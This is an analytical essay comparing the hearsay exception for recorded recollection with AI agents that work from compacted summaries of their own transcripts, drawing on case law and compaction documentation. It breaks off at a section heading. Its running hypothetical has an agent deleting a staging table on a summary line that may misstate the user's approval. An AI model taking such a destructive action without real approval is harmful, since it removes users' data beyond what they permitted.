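# Recorded recollection in evidence law as a model for an AI agent's self-written memory

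## The legal rule and the agent's summary

Recorded recollection is an exception to the rule against hearsay, under which courts in the United States usually refuse to accept a statement made outside the courtroom as proof of what it says. The exception covers a record that a witness wrote, or accepted as correct, while the matter was fresh in her mind, if she can no longer remember it well enough to testify about it. In federal courts the exception is Federal Rule of Evidence 803(5). Older judges and writers call it past recollection recorded.

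Here, an AI agent is a language model that works through a long task by calling software tools. A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, so when the log of the work exceeds that limit, software replaces the earlier part with a summary and the agent continues from there. Anything the agent then reports about its earlier work rests on the summary, much as a forgetful witness's evidence rests on her notebook. Judges and scholars have argued for more than two centuries about when such a notebook deserves belief, and they disagree about why. Some treat the record as the witness's own testimony, some treat it as hearsay with unusually good guarantees of reliability, and others consider only how the record was made, whoever wrote it. The disagreement matters for agents because an agent's summary may be written by the agent itself or by something else.

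A woman sees a car hit a cyclist and drive off. She writes the plate number on the back of an envelope, or she calls it out and her companion writes it down. At the trial a year later, she remembers the collision but not the plate number. Similarly, a coding agent has spent hours reorganising a company's database and is now working from a summary. The summary contains the line "the user approved deleting the staging table" (a table that holds data temporarily before it moves to its final place). Either the agent or a separate summarising model may have written that line. If it is wrong, the agent may delete data without anyone's approval.

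### Hearsay and its dangers

A statement is hearsay if the declarant, the person who made it, did not make it while testifying at the current hearing and a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. The Advisory Committee that drafted the Federal Rules gives an example of statements offered for another purpose in its notes, which accompany the rules in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). A manufacturer that had cancelled a dealer's franchise could offer customers' letters of complaint to show why it acted. The letters were not hearsay because, for that purpose, it did not matter whether the complaints were justified.

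The agent's line can likewise be used in two ways. An engineer can cite it to explain why the agent deleted the table, and that explanation is complete even if the line is false. But if the engineer uses it to determine whether the user approved the deletion, they are relying on its truth, and the usual reasons for distrusting hearsay apply.

Those reasons concern the ways an account can mislead. The Committee listed perception, memory and narration. Some lists add sincerity, which the Committee regarded as an aspect of the other three. The woman with the envelope may have taken a B for an 8 in poor light. She may have swapped two digits between seeing the plate and finding a pen, or written a 1 that anyone else would read as a 7. If the driver was a neighbour she disliked, she may have made it all up. Suppose the agent's user had typed "yes, clean up staging when you're done". It is far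 from clear that this permits deleting a table. A summariser that turns it into "the user approved deleting the staging table" has resolved the ambiguity, and a later reader can't tell from the summary that there was one.

Anglo-American courts respond to these dangers by asking witnesses to testify on oath, in the presence of the judge or jury, and subject to cross-examination. The Committee suspected that the oath had lost some of its force. Presence lets the jury watch the witness's manner, and a witness may find it harder to lie in front of the person she is accusing. Cross-examination is the most important of the three, but even there the Committee wrote of a "belief, or perhaps hope" that it exposes faults of perception, memory and narration. When the woman wrote on her envelope, she was not under oath, no jury was watching, and no lawyer could ask her about the light.

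Still, nobody proposes to exclude every statement that falls short of the ideal. The Committee thought that much hearsay is better evidence than much testimony given in court, and that it would be folly to go without evidence just because it is less than the best. It considered three options: admitting all hearsay, having judges weigh each statement individually with advance notice to the other side, or keeping the common law's general ban, with exceptions for types of statement whose circumstances are supposed to make them trustworthy.

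The Committee chose the list because it wanted some particular assurance of credibility before a court admitted the word of an absent declarant. It also feared that weighing statements individually would leave too much to each judge and make rulings hard to predict. It acknowledged the standard complaints that the list is bulky, does a poor job of separating good hearsay from bad, and inhibits the growth of the law. Anyone who designs a system of agents faces a similar choice between trusting a whole class of summaries because of how they arise and checking each one.

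### What Rule 803(5) requires

Recorded recollection is one of the exceptions to the rule against hearsay. Rule 803(5) covers a record of something the witness used to know but, by the time of the trial, can't remember "well enough to testify fully and accurately". The rule requires that she made or adopted the record "when the matter was fresh in the witness's memory" and that it "accurately reflects the witness's knowledge". If the judge admits the record, counsel or the witness may read it aloud to the jury, but only the opposing side may put it in as an exhibit.

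A party that wants to use such a record has to lay a foundation, which means showing the facts that make the evidence admissible. For this exception the foundation comes to four items:

1. **First-hand knowledge.** The witness once knew the matter herself. The woman saw the plate. A passer-by who heard about it afterwards did not.
2. **A record made or adopted while the matter was fresh.** She wrote on the envelope within moments, or she looked at what her companion had written and accepted it as right.
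3. **Accuracy.** The record matches what she knew at the time. Usually she shows this by vouching for it now.
4. **Insufficient memory today.** She cannot give the plate from memory well enough to testify fully and accurately.

In *Baker v. State*, Moylan (1977), writing for a Maryland appeals court, reduced the foundation for admitting a record to two requirements. The witness must have made or adopted the record while she still remembered the event, and she must be able to vouch now that she knew it was accurate when she did so. His version does not require memory loss, because Maryland then admitted a properly founded record regardless of what the witness could still recall. Moylan noted that this was a minority position among American courts and that John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading treatise on evidence, preferred it. The federal rule follows the majority in requiring some loss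 of memory.

The drafters placed recorded recollection among the hearsay exceptions that apply whether or not the declarant is available to testify. In practice, she usually has to testify anyway, because she is the person who can supply the foundation. A lawyer can then cross-examine her under oath, but she can add nothing to what the envelope records about the plate number, the point that matters most.

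### Refreshed recollection

Lawyers also use documents to jog a witness's memory, and this looks so much like recorded recollection that trial judges confuse the two. In *Baker*, that confusion led to the reversal of a Maryland murder conviction. A Baltimore jury had convicted Teretha Baker of murdering and robbing Gaither Martin. Before Martin died, a police officer named Bolton drove him to hospital, stopping on the way where a colleague, Officer Hucke, was holding Baker. The defence wanted to show that Martin had looked at her there and said she was not one of his attackers. Bolton testified that he did not know whom they had confronted. Defence counsel asked to show him Hucke's report of the encounter, hoping it would refresh his memory. The trial judge refused because Bolton had not written the report.

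Moylan held that the judge had applied the wrong test, and his court ordered a new trial. If counsel had offered the report as evidence, the judge would have been right to refuse, because no one had shown that Bolton wrote it or had read and approved it. But counsel wanted only to see whether reading it would help Bolton remember. A document used to revive a memory is not evidence. The witness puts it aside and testifies from what he now remembers, and the jury judges that testimony, so it does not matter who wrote the document or when, or whether it is accurate. Moylan's examples of things that may revive a memory include a line of Kipling and a whiff of hickory smoke. The opposing side may inspect the document and show it to the jury, but only to test whether it revived the witness's memory.

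A federal appeals court had made the same distinction a generation earlier. In *United States v. Riccardi* (Kalodner, 1949), prosecutors accused a man of fraudulently moving a household's worth of antiques, linen and silver from New Jersey to Arizona. He admitted receiving some of the goods but disputed their number and quality. The owner, Doris Farid, had made longhand notes as the movers carried things out and had typed them up later, but she could find only one of the original sheets. The prosecution eventually showed her lists taken from the indictment, with the dates and values removed. She testified that she recognised every item, telling the trial judge, "I lived with these things, your Honor, I know them." An antique dealer who had often visited the house used the same lists to recall the objects and value them.

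The defendant objected that neither witness had made the lists at the time of the move. This would have been a serious problem if the lists had been offered as records of past recollection. Kalodner's court found the objection irrelevant because the trial judge was satisfied that both witnesses were speaking from memory. Nobody could recite so many objects unaided, but a person who had lived among them could plausibly recognise each one when she saw its name.

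The reasoning in *Riccardi* also explains why courts are stricter with the record than with the prompt. When a witness claims to remember, counsel can probe what she saw, how well her memory works and whether she is honest, and her evidence loses value if she starts to plead forgetfulness. A witness who relies on a record has already said that she forgets, which Kalodner called a "refuge" from criticism. The court must then rely on the record instead of her memory, so it needs to know more about the record.

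Kalodner wrote that refreshed and recorded recollection converge in practice, and that the difference is often one of degree. A helpful witness may give way to suggestion and deceive herself into "remembering" whatever is on the page, so the trial judge has to decide whether she is recalling or merely reading aloud. To show the gradations, Kalodner quoted a classification of witnesses by the evidence scholar Edmund Morgan. Some read the note and remember everything. Others remember making the note and some of the facts in it, or only that something happened and that they made a note of it. Still others remember nothing, including writing the note. According to Morgan, a witness's recollection has been refreshed only if she ends up testifying entirely from present memory. In every other case, the court is accepting an out-of-court statement for its truth.

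The agent is like a witness whose memory the note fails to refresh. A note can refresh a memory only if the witness still has one. A language model's weights, the numbers set by training, ordinarily do not change while the agent works, so once the user's message about staging is no longer in the text the model can read, the model has no memory of it for the summary to refresh. The agent may report the approval fluently, as though it remembered, but it has only the summary to rely on. The closer legal comparison is therefore with recorded recollection, which has stricter standards.

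### How compaction works

Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, short pieces of text that are often parts of words. Anthropic's recent models hold up to one million tokens. Everything in a request counts towards the limit: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, tool definitions, tool results, images and documents. Whatever the model writes also counts, including its reasoning for the current turn.

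A long coding task produces a long transcript, which is the full log of messages, actions and tool results. As the transcript fills the window, the model becomes less accurate and recalls details less well, even before the transcript reaches the window's limit. Developers shorten what the model sees to stay within the limit and to reduce these errors. They usually do this by compaction, which replaces a long stretch of transcript with a shorter summary.

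An earlier edition of the company's documentation, Anthropic's *Compaction*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. The software counts the tokens coming in and detects that they have passed a trigger, by default 150,000.
2. The model generates a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The software places the summary in a specially marked block.
4. The model continues its response from the shortened context. On later requests the software drops every message that came before the block.

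In the running example, the user's actual words about the staging table come before the block, and the model no longer receives them after the fourth step. Its only record of the approval is whatever the summary says about it. If the summary omits the approval, the model has no record of the exchange.

The arrangement has since become more flexible. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, which describes the current service, developers can request a summary when they choose or let the software summarise at a threshold. The summary can cover only the older turns and leave recent ones word for word, so an agent may be working from both exact text and summary. Developers can also replace the standard summarising prompt or use their own summariser instead of the built-in one. They can compact the conversation again when it grows long.

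OpenAI offers compaction with the same two kinds of trigger, but it returns an encrypted item that the company describes as opaque and not meant for people to read. The item carries forward the important state and reasoning in fewer tokens, and the developer passes on the compacted window in place of the full transcript. This design is awkward for anyone who wants to treat the summary as a record, because an engineer who suspects that the agent has the approval wrong cannot read what the compacted context contains about it, whereas a lawyer can read the plate on the envelope.

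Compaction can leave the transcript intact. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* explains that in Inspect, the institute's framework for testing models, the procedure changes only what the model receives as input, and the agent keeps the complete history. Inspect can also warn a model that compaction is coming, so that it can save important decisions to files first. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has a version that saves the old messages to a file before replacing them with a summary. The summary includes the file's location, so an agent with the right tool can reopen it. LangChain's plainer version drops the messages and leaves no way to recover them. An agent that reopens the file is still not remembering in the human sense, but it has the user's exact words in front of it again, which puts it in a better position than a witness with an envelope.

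### Who writes the summary

A self-written summary is one that a model writes of its own work, for its own later use, with the transcript in its context. The procedure in Anthropic's earlier edition fits this description closely, since the model doing the task also wrote the summary and developers could not assign a different one. The default prompt began "You have written a partial transcript for the initial task above". It included an instruction to write whatever would help the model continue, such as the state of the work, next steps and lessons learned, and a warning that the raw history might no longer be accessible afterwards. The corresponding witness is the woman who writes down the plate number herself because she expects to forget it.

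An externally written summary comes from a different model, a tool or a person. Google's *Compress agent context for performance*, part of its Agent Development Kit documentation, shows developers how to specify which model writes the summary. In one sample configuration, the software summarises events one to three when the third finishes, and events three to six when the sixth finishes, so each summary overlaps slightly with the one before. Strands Agents, another toolkit, lets a developer assign the summary to a separate agent, which may use its own tools while summarising. Chrome for Developers' *Session compacting with the Prompt API* describes a method for models that run in the browser. A summarising tool condenses each message, then the program closes the old session and starts a new one from the condensed messages.

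The wording of the prompts reflects the change of writer. In a version of Google's kit in the Rust programming language, the source file *compaction.rs*, available on docs.rs, contains a default prompt that presents the material as "a conversation history between a user and an AI agent". A summariser given this prompt reads the exchange about staging as an outsider. It resembles the companion with the pen, except that the companion hears the woman call out the plate and she can glance at what he has written. None of the arrangements just described includes a step in which the working agent checks the summary against the transcript before the transcript leaves its context.

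Some summaries fall between the two definitions. In Inspect, a developer who asks for a summary may name a different model to write it, and UK AISI's example names a small OpenAI model. If the developer names none, the agent's own model writes it, under a general prompt that asks for the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context worth keeping. The model that did the work then reads the log of that work, but in a fresh call and under different instructions. The summary is the agent's own record if being written by the same model is enough, but probably not if the writer has to be in the middle of the work, continuing from its own last action. Evidence law has no ruling on this question because a human witness can't be copied.

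The line about the staging table easily meets two of the legal requirements. The working model had something like first-hand knowledge, because the user's message was once in its context, and it now has something like lost memory, because compaction removed the message. Freshness and accuracy are harder to establish. The model may have written the summary a hundred thousand tokens after the user typed the message, and the agent that now relies on the line doesn't remember writing it, so it can't vouch from memory that the line is accurate.

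### A declarant is a person

The hearsay rule does not literally apply to any of these summaries. Rule 801, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's text, counts as a statement anything that a person asserts in speech or writing, or by a gesture or other conduct meant to assert it, and defines a declarant as the person who made the statement. A language model is not a person in that sense. The rule also mentions statements by a party's "agent or employee", but "agent" there has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, and the drafters were not thinking of software. Under the rule's wording, the line about the staging table would not be hearsay, so a court would not need Rule 803(5) to admit it. The parties would have to argue about its reliability on other grounds.

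The summary is still risky despite that gap in the definition. The Committee confined hearsay to intended assertions because it thought the dangers were slight when a person acts without meaning to assert anything. A man who opens an umbrella, for example, is unlikely to be lying about the rain. The line in the agent's summary, however, has the form of an assertion, and the agent will treat it as one when it decides whether to delete the table. A misreading or careless paraphrase in the summary can therefore do the same damage as one in a witness's note.

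The lawyers' reasons for the rule can therefore be relevant to agents even though the rule itself cannot apply to them. But each reason was developed with people in mind, who fear prosecution for perjury and whose memories fade gradually. A model has every word of a passage until the passage leaves its context window, and then it loses the whole passage at once.

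## The record as the witness's own testimony

When the woman with the envelope reads the plate number to the jury, it is natural to say that only one person has spoken. She saw the plate, wrote the number down, and now swears that the number on the envelope is the one she saw. The usual objection to hearsay is that the speaker is not in court to answer questions. If the envelope and the testimony are a single account by a single witness, that objection does not apply.

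Lawyers say that such a witness adopts the record. They use the same word when a witness approves a companion's note while the matter is fresh, but here the witness adopts the record in the witness box, perhaps years later. The Advisory Committee accepted the principle for earlier statements in general, writing in its notes on Rule 801 that if a witness admits making a statement and says it was true, "he adopts the statement and there is no hearsay problem". It still classed recorded recollection as hearsay, partly because it doubted that anyone can properly cross-examine a witness who has forgotten.

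Scottish judges have applied the principle to a forgetful witness without that hesitation. *Jamieson v HM Advocate (No 2)* (1994), decided by the High Court of Justiciary, concerned a jury's conviction of Brian Jamieson for attempted murder. On the day of the attack, Marianne Robertson told a detective that she had seen Jamieson kicking the victim. At the trial she first said she had seen nothing, then said she could not remember what she had told the police, but that whatever it was must be true. The detective told the court what she had said. Jamieson's lawyers objected that this was hearsay. The court disagreed, because Robertson had incorporated the statement into her own testimony by saying it was true. Her evidence in court and the detective's implicated Jamieson in the assault only when taken together.

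Scotland also has a statutory version in section 260 of its Criminal Procedure Act 1995, headed *Admissibility of prior statements of witnesses* (2015). The statement must be in a document, the witness must say that he made it and "adopts it as his evidence", and he must have been competent to testify when he made it. None of these conditions concerns how fresh the events were in his memory. That makes sense if the record is testimony, since courts don't refuse to hear a witness because the events happened long ago. The appeal court has said that lawyers should have asked a man to adopt his statement even though a head injury had erased his memory of making it, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Witness's injury-induced memory loss not a "mental condition"*.

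The High Court of Justiciary's *Practice Note No. 2 of 2017* (2017) reminded lawyers that a jury may be able to treat a witness's earlier statement as proof of fact if the witness adopts it. If the witness contradicts the statement and does not adopt it, the jury may use it only to judge whether to believe the witness.

### The fiction in *Curtis v. Bradley*

American judges once explained recorded recollection in much the same way, and the best-known description of their reasoning comes from a judge who rejected it. The case concerned a house that Simeon Plumb built for Frederick Bradley with money advanced by a merchant, Lewis Curtis. Every Saturday Plumb told Curtis at his store which men had worked that week and for how long. Curtis wrote the names, hours and sums on a slip of paper, paid Plumb the total and filed the slip. Bradley moved in and refused to pay. Curtis sued him and won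 $2,974.51, and Bradley appealed, partly because the trial judge had marked the slips as exhibits.

Hamersley, deciding the appeal in *Curtis v. Bradley* in 1894, treated the case as one where neither man could recall the dates, names or amounts, even after looking at the slips. He explained that a paper could not be used to refresh a memory it did not revive, yet a fair trial seemed impossible without it. Judges had therefore let the witness read the paper aloud and had treated the knowledge he once had "as still existing". They admitted the contents as his testimony but excluded the paper itself.

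Hamersley called this a "palpable fiction" and thought it went too far. Every court let the jury hear the words and conclude that they were true. Since the paper was the "original and only proof" of those words, a court that allowed the reading had in effect admitted the paper. The pretence was also unnecessary. A lawyer can prove the size of a man's foot by producing a plaster cast and calling witnesses to show that it was taken accurately. Hamersley saw no real difference between the cast and a slip on which Curtis had accurately written the week's wages. The other side could cross-examine Curtis and Plumb about how they had made the slips. If someone insisted on calling the slips hearsay, Hamersley would have admitted them as an exception.

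He was surely right about the witness's state of mind. Hale (1930) made the same point in psychological terms in *The Use by a Witness of His Prior Testimony*, writing that when a witness relies on a record of past recollection, the memory "attaches wholly to the memorandum" and the facts do not come back.

The first view can survive this criticism if its defenders stop claiming that the witness still knows the number. They can say instead that testifying means taking responsibility for an assertion, which a witness can do while reading. If a shopkeeper's lawyer asks what she charged for a hundred items and she reads the prices from her own invoice, most people would say that she has answered the question. Lummus (1943) gave this version of the view for the highest court in Massachusetts in *David Bendett vs. Anne Bendett, administratrix*, writing that the witness may "adopt the writing as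 his expression of the fact" and read it to the jury as part of his testimony. This version doesn't require anyone to pretend that the witness remembers the fact.

### Reading aloud and keeping the paper back

If the record is testimony, the jury should receive it like other testimony. Jurors have to remember what witnesses said, but they can usually take exhibits into the jury room. The older practice was therefore to let the witness read the record aloud and to keep the paper from the jury. Judges worried that jurors would give more weight to a document they had in front of them than to the spoken evidence.

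*Bendett* shows how fine the distinction could become. David Bendett said that he had lent money to his brother, who had since died, and he testified from a diary in which he had recorded the loans. Lummus would let a witness read such a book to the jury and even show it to them. But he held that the trial judge was wrong to admit the diary as an exhibit, that is, as evidence in its own right. He reasoned that a writing might carry weight apart from the witness's adoption of it, and that neither side was entitled to that extra weight unless the writing was admissible on another ground. He still let the verdict stand, because the jury had already heard everything material in the diary.

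Twelve years later the same court gave up the distinction. In *Abraham F. Fisher vs. Manuel Swartz* (Spalding, 1955), a contractor had testified from a list of more than a hundred charges for repairing a house. Spalding pointed out that the witness will nearly always have read the record aloud before anyone offers it as an exhibit, so the error in admitting it will nearly always be harmless. He preferred "a less squeamish approach" and held that admitting the record was not an error at all, although a judge could still exclude a paper likely to mislead the jury.

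By then most American courts had moved the same way. *Past Recollection Recorded* (Westman, 1975) counted courts' positions just before the Federal Rules took effect. The division over exhibits is separate from the one over whether the witness must have lost her memory. Maryland, for example, was in the minority on memory loss and in the majority on exhibits.

| Rule | What the jury receives | Where it applied in 1975, according to Westman |
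|---|---|---|
| Majority | The paper itself, as an exhibit | 29 states and most federal courts |
| Minority | A reading aloud, without sight of the paper | 11 states |
| Compromise | The paper, but only as an aid to the witness's testimony | Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin |
| California's rule, copied in Rule 803(5) | A reading aloud, and the paper only if the opposing side offers it | California, and federal courts under the new rules |

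Hawaii stood apart, with a decision of 1897 that kept the memorandum out altogether.

Westman thought the compromise failed to explain what kind of evidence the paper was if it had no force of its own. He also criticized Rule 803(5), describing it as the minority rule with a softening clause that would rarely matter, since an opposing party will seldom want the jury to have the document. He noted that the federal drafters had chosen the minority rule although most federal courts had already abandoned it. The drafters classified the record as hearsay, which implies that it is a statement separate from the testimony, but they kept the practice of reading it aloud, which judges had developed on the theory that the record was part of the testimony.

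The practice is still routine. In a courtroom script from the Oklahoma Bar Association's *Refreshing Witness Memory* (2024), a witness apologises that the document did not help and says, "I just can't remember." The lawyer then turns to Rule 803(5) and asks how soon after the accident the witness wrote the statement.

### The summary as the agent's memory

On the first view, an agent's self-written summary is its memory in another format, so relying on it needs no more justification than remembering does. In the middle of a task, the agent knows what the user typed only because the message is in its context window. Compaction moves its knowledge of the task from a long text to a shorter one, and the agent uses both in the same way, by reading them as it generates its next words.

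The agent's case is stronger than the witness's in one respect. The plate number could be in the woman's memory or on the envelope, and the old fiction was that a witness still remembered what was on the paper. An agent working without saved files has only one place to hold information, its context window, so the fiction isn't needed.

People can usually rely on memory without justifying it, and having to justify it every time would be impractical. Someone who remembers locking the door goes to work, and she goes back to check only if she has a reason to doubt the memory. An agent likewise builds on conclusions it reached earlier in a transcript without working them out again, and a summary it wrote is also its own output.

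An externally written summary has no such claim. Another system has told the agent something, and the agent needs a reason to trust that system, as the woman would need a reason to trust a stranger who handed her an envelope with a plate number on it. The line "the user approved deleting the staging table" would be a memory if the agent wrote it but a report if a separate model did.

The law allows a record written by someone else to become the witness's own in one way. Curtis wrote the slips, but Plumb knew the hours, and the court accepted the slips because each man testified to his part. Hale quotes Edmund Morgan's argument that the "combined oaths" of two such people verify a record as fully as if one of them had both observed the facts and written them down. A working agent that checked an outside summary against the transcript before losing the transcript would have a comparable claim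 to the summary. Without that check, the agent cannot claim the summary as its own under the first view, however accurate it is.

### What the parallel needs

Compaction does more than put the record into "another format", because the summariser had to interpret the user's ambiguous message about staging. A defender can fairly reply that human memory also keeps the gist of a conversation and loses the words, and that people rely on it anyway. But people trust that gist less when they learn that they often get such things wrong, so calling the summary a memory does not settle how far to trust it.

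The human witness also brings to court what she still remembers. The woman remembers the collision, where she was standing and that she had a pen. Curtis and Plumb remembered their Saturday meetings, and Hamersley limited his ruling to a witness who "testifies to the transaction" and has forgotten only the details. Westman quotes an Arizona court's argument that a lawyer can still question such a witness about her honesty and her ability to observe. The lawyer can't test her memory of the event, but she has already admitted that she has none.

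The first view does not require the witness to remember the collision, but she must have some basis for saying that the record is hers and was correct. Otherwise, her adoption of it is empty. Robertson at least remembered speaking to the police.

An agent may have less than that after compaction. It still has its standing instructions and any recent turns the software kept word for word. A label on the summary may be evidence of who wrote it, but not that it is accurate. Everything else the agent has about the removed part of the task comes from the summary. If the summary also mentions that the user was in a hurry to free up space, that detail cannot corroborate the approval, because the same writer produced both in one pass. The woman's memory of the collision, by contrast, is independent of her envelope, and a lawyer can compare the two.

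The other fact about the human witness, that she is the same person who made the record, is essential, because otherwise the earlier words would not be her own testimony. This is so obvious for people that lawyers rarely have to argue about it, but it is hard to say what would make an agent the same one that wrote the record. Having the same weights is not enough, because a developer can run one model in thousands of separate tasks at once, and a summary from another company's task is not this agent's memory. Continuing the same task is not enough either, because the task also continues when a separate model writes the summary.

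A defender can require both the same model and the same task, but then she has to explain why the model matters when both kinds of summary come from the same transcript and occupy the same place in the context. Perhaps a model selects the details it will need, or reads its own phrasing as it was meant. Those are claims about accuracy, and they would have to be tested. The first view was attractive because it seemed to let an agent rely on its own summary without such tests.

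When the software has saved the old messages to a file, it matters whether the agent treats the line as a memory or as a document. People seldom look for documents to confirm what they clearly remember, and an agent that treats the approval as a memory will probably delete the table without checking. If it treats the line as Hamersley treated the slips, as a paper that somebody made in a particular way, it has a reason to ask how the line was written. Before deleting anything, it can then open the file and read what the user typed.

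## The record as hearsay admitted for its guarantees

Hamersley thought judges should stop pretending that a witness still knew what was on the paper. On this view, the plate number on the envelope is hearsay, because a woman wrote it out of court a year ago and a lawyer now wants the jury to believe it. Her presence in the courtroom does not change that. The court lets the jury hear the number because the circumstances in which she wrote it made certain errors less likely. Without those circumstances, the court should refuse the record even if every digit is in her handwriting.

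The Advisory Committee treated recorded recollection as a hearsay exception when it drafted the federal rules. In its notes, it justified all the exceptions in Rule 803 on the theory that a hearsay statement may have "circumstantial guarantees of trustworthiness" strong enough that the court can do without the declarant's own testimony. For recorded recollection, the guarantee is that the witness made the record "while events were still fresh in mind" and that it reflects them accurately.

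The mention of accuracy is puzzling, because accuracy is what the circumstances of a record's making ought to establish. Freshness is one of those circumstances, since a record made at once tends to be more reliable than one made months later. But accuracy can't be a reason for believing the record unless something else shows that the record is accurate. The Committee chose not to spell out how a party should prove the witness's knowledge, the timing or the accuracy, and left those matters to the circumstances of each case.

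### Which safeguard answers which danger

Other exceptions in Rule 803 illustrate the theory. Courts admit what a patient tells a doctor in order to get treatment, because the patient has a strong motive to tell the truth. "A car hit me" qualifies, but "the car went through a red light" ordinarily does not, presumably because treatment doesn't depend on who was at fault. Courts also admit what people blurt out under the stress of a startling event, on the theory that excitement leaves them unable to invent a story. Critics objected that excitement also makes people worse observers. A safeguard can reduce one danger and increase another, so it helps to take the requirements of Rule 803(5) one at a time.

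| Requirement | Danger it reduces | What can still go wrong with the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| First-hand knowledge | Errors in other people's accounts | She saw the plate herself but took a B for an 8 |
| A record made or adopted while the matter was fresh | Fading memory | She swapped two digits while looking for a pen |
| Accuracy, usually shown by her vouching | Careless or dishonest writing | She vouches honestly for a mistake she never noticed |
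| Insufficient memory today | None of them | Everything above |

The Committee conceded that a witness's loss of memory, the requirement in the last row, adds nothing to the accuracy of her record. It kept the requirement to discourage lawyers from preparing statements for use at trial.

Freshness is the most important guarantee. Hale explained that once a witness has forgotten an event, a lawyer can no longer test how well she remembered it when she wrote it down. The court therefore limits how long after the event she can have made the record. But Hale thought a court could drop the limit if another safeguard served the same purpose. His example was a transcript of the witness's evidence at an earlier trial, which might date from years after the event. Cross-examination at that trial had already tested how well she observed and remembered, and Hale considered this a complete substitute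 for freshness.

His argument makes sense only if the record is hearsay that needs safeguards. Scotland's statute treats an adopted statement as testimony, so freshness is not a safeguard there. The hearsay view explains why American courts require freshness and when they might reasonably drop the requirement.

The rule offers the least protection against errors of perception. It doesn't address the light, the distance or the woman's eyesight, and a record made within seconds may faithfully preserve a misreading. A lawyer can ask her about these in court, but she may no longer remember how clearly she saw the plate. Problems of narration are sometimes easier to fix, since she can explain, for example, that she writes her ones like sevens.

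Even reading the record aloud instead of giving it to jurors can count as a safeguard. UNC School of Government's *Recorded Recollection [Rule 803(5)]*, a guide for North Carolina prosecutors, quotes the official commentary on that state's version of the rule. The commentary's reason for keeping the paper from jurors is that lawyers can't effectively cross-examine it, which does not depend on the old fiction about the witness's knowledge.

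The guide also describes two cases in which a witness's own words failed the test. In *State v. Hollingsworth* (1985), a woman testified that a letter in her handwriting was a lie, that her sister had told her what to write, and that she had no memory of the events when she wrote it. The appeal court held that the trial judge should not have admitted the letter as recorded recollection. In *State v. Wilson* (2009), the court accepted that an audio recording can be a record under the rule. But capturing the witness's words exactly did not make them reliable, and the court excluded the recording because she did not recall speaking to the police and testified that in her condition she had been "liable to say anything".

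### Why the exception is in Rule 803

The Committee considered two other places for recorded recollection. One was Rule 801(d)(1), which treats certain earlier statements by a testifying witness as not hearsay. That rule applies only if the witness is "subject to cross-examination" about the statement, and the Committee doubted that a witness who had forgotten the matter met this requirement.

The doubt looks weaker now than it did in the 1970s. The note to the New York courts' rule 8.25, *Past Recollection Recorded*, quotes *United States v. Owens* (1988). In that case the Supreme Court held that a defendant's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him guarantees an opportunity for effective cross-examination, but not its success. The defence need only be able to bring out such things as the witness's bias, inattention, poor eyesight or bad memory. In *People v. Tapia* (2019),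 New York's highest court relied on *Owens* when it upheld the use of a witness's grand jury testimony as past recollection recorded.

Still, *Owens* set a constitutional minimum for procedure, and evidence can meet it without being reliable. A lawyer can show that the woman has poor eyesight without getting closer to knowing whether she misread this plate. The Committee's doubt remains reasonable on that question, which matters most to the jury.

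The Supreme Court of the United States (2026) issued an order in April that widens Rule 801(d)(1) from December 1, 2026. Until then, an earlier statement that contradicts a witness's testimony is exempt from the definition of hearsay only if the witness made it under penalty of perjury at a formal proceeding or in a deposition. The amendment removes that condition but keeps the words "subject to cross-examination". The rule will still cover only statements that are inconsistent or consistent with the witness's testimony, or that identify a person. If the woman says only that she has forgotten the plate number, she has given no testimony about it that the envelope could contradict or support.

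The other possible place was Rule 804, which covers unavailable declarants and counts a witness as unavailable if she testifies that she does not remember the subject. The Committee decided against it because the unavailability involved was "of a limited and peculiar nature". It did not elaborate, but the contrast with another Rule 804 exception is clear. That exception covers the last words of a person who believes she is dying, and the court may have no other way to get her account, whereas the woman with the envelope is in the courtroom and has forgotten only the plate number.

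The reasoning behind Rule 803 is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to believe an agent's summary than the reasoning behind Rule 801(d)(1) or Rule 804. If a summary says that the user approved deleting the staging table, Rule 803's reasoning would have her examine how that line was written and whether anything about the process made a mistake unlikely. Under the reasoning of Rule 801(d)(1), she would believe the summary because she can question the agent about it, but the agent can only consult the summary again. Under the reasoning of Rule 804, she would accept the summary because nothing better is available. That is false if the software kept the transcript, and even when it is true, it does not make the line any more accurate.

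Westman found that American courts frequently justified recorded recollection by both the trustworthiness of the writing and the need for it. In his view, the writing stands by itself as a record of facts, and attaching it to the witness's testimony adds nothing to its value.

### Adopting a record that someone else wrote

If admissibility depends on the safeguards, a record written by another person should be acceptable when it has the same safeguards. Rule 803(5) allows for this with the words "made or adopted by the witness." The version that the Supreme Court sent to Congress did not include those words. It covered a record "shown to have been made when the matter was fresh in his memory" and did not specify who had to make it.

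The House Judiciary Committee added the words "or adopted by the witness", modelled on the Jencks Act, which requires federal prosecutors to give the defence certain earlier statements by their witnesses. Read literally, the change could have narrowed the rule, because it required the witness to have made or adopted the record, whereas the original wording left room for a record made by anyone.

The Senate Judiciary Committee accepted the change on the understanding that it did not narrow the rule. The committee observed that, under the drafters' note, a record's accuracy mattered more than who made it. It wanted the rule to cover an employer who dictates to a secretary, a secretary who writes a memorandum at the employer's direction, and information that passes along a chain of people, as in *Curtis v. Bradley*. It also explained that a witness who did not prepare a report adopts it by examining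 it and finding it accurate.

Capra, in *Advisory Committee Notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, warned lawyers that the original notes can mislead where Congress changed the rule they describe. In their note, the drafters approved of records made by several people, but they wrote it before Congress inserted "by the witness". The Senate's report is therefore better evidence that the rule still covers such records.

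North Carolina courts have considered how much a witness must check a statement to adopt it. In one case that the UNC School of Government describes, a witness read a statement he had given to a detective and corrected it, and the court held that he had adopted it. In another, the court also found adoption where a woman whose husband had threatened and assaulted her was free to edit her statement but declined. A third witness testified that she had signed her statement without reading it, which was not enough to adopt it. According to the court in the assault case, a signature is evidence of adoption but is neither necessary nor conclusive.

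These decisions fit the hearsay view well, since a signature on an unread page reduces none of the dangers. The assault case is the least convincing. A witness may decline to edit a statement because she has read it closely and found it right, or because she is exhausted and wants to go home. Corrections are better evidence because they show that the witness noticed what was on the page and compared it with what she remembered.

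### Records that depend on two people

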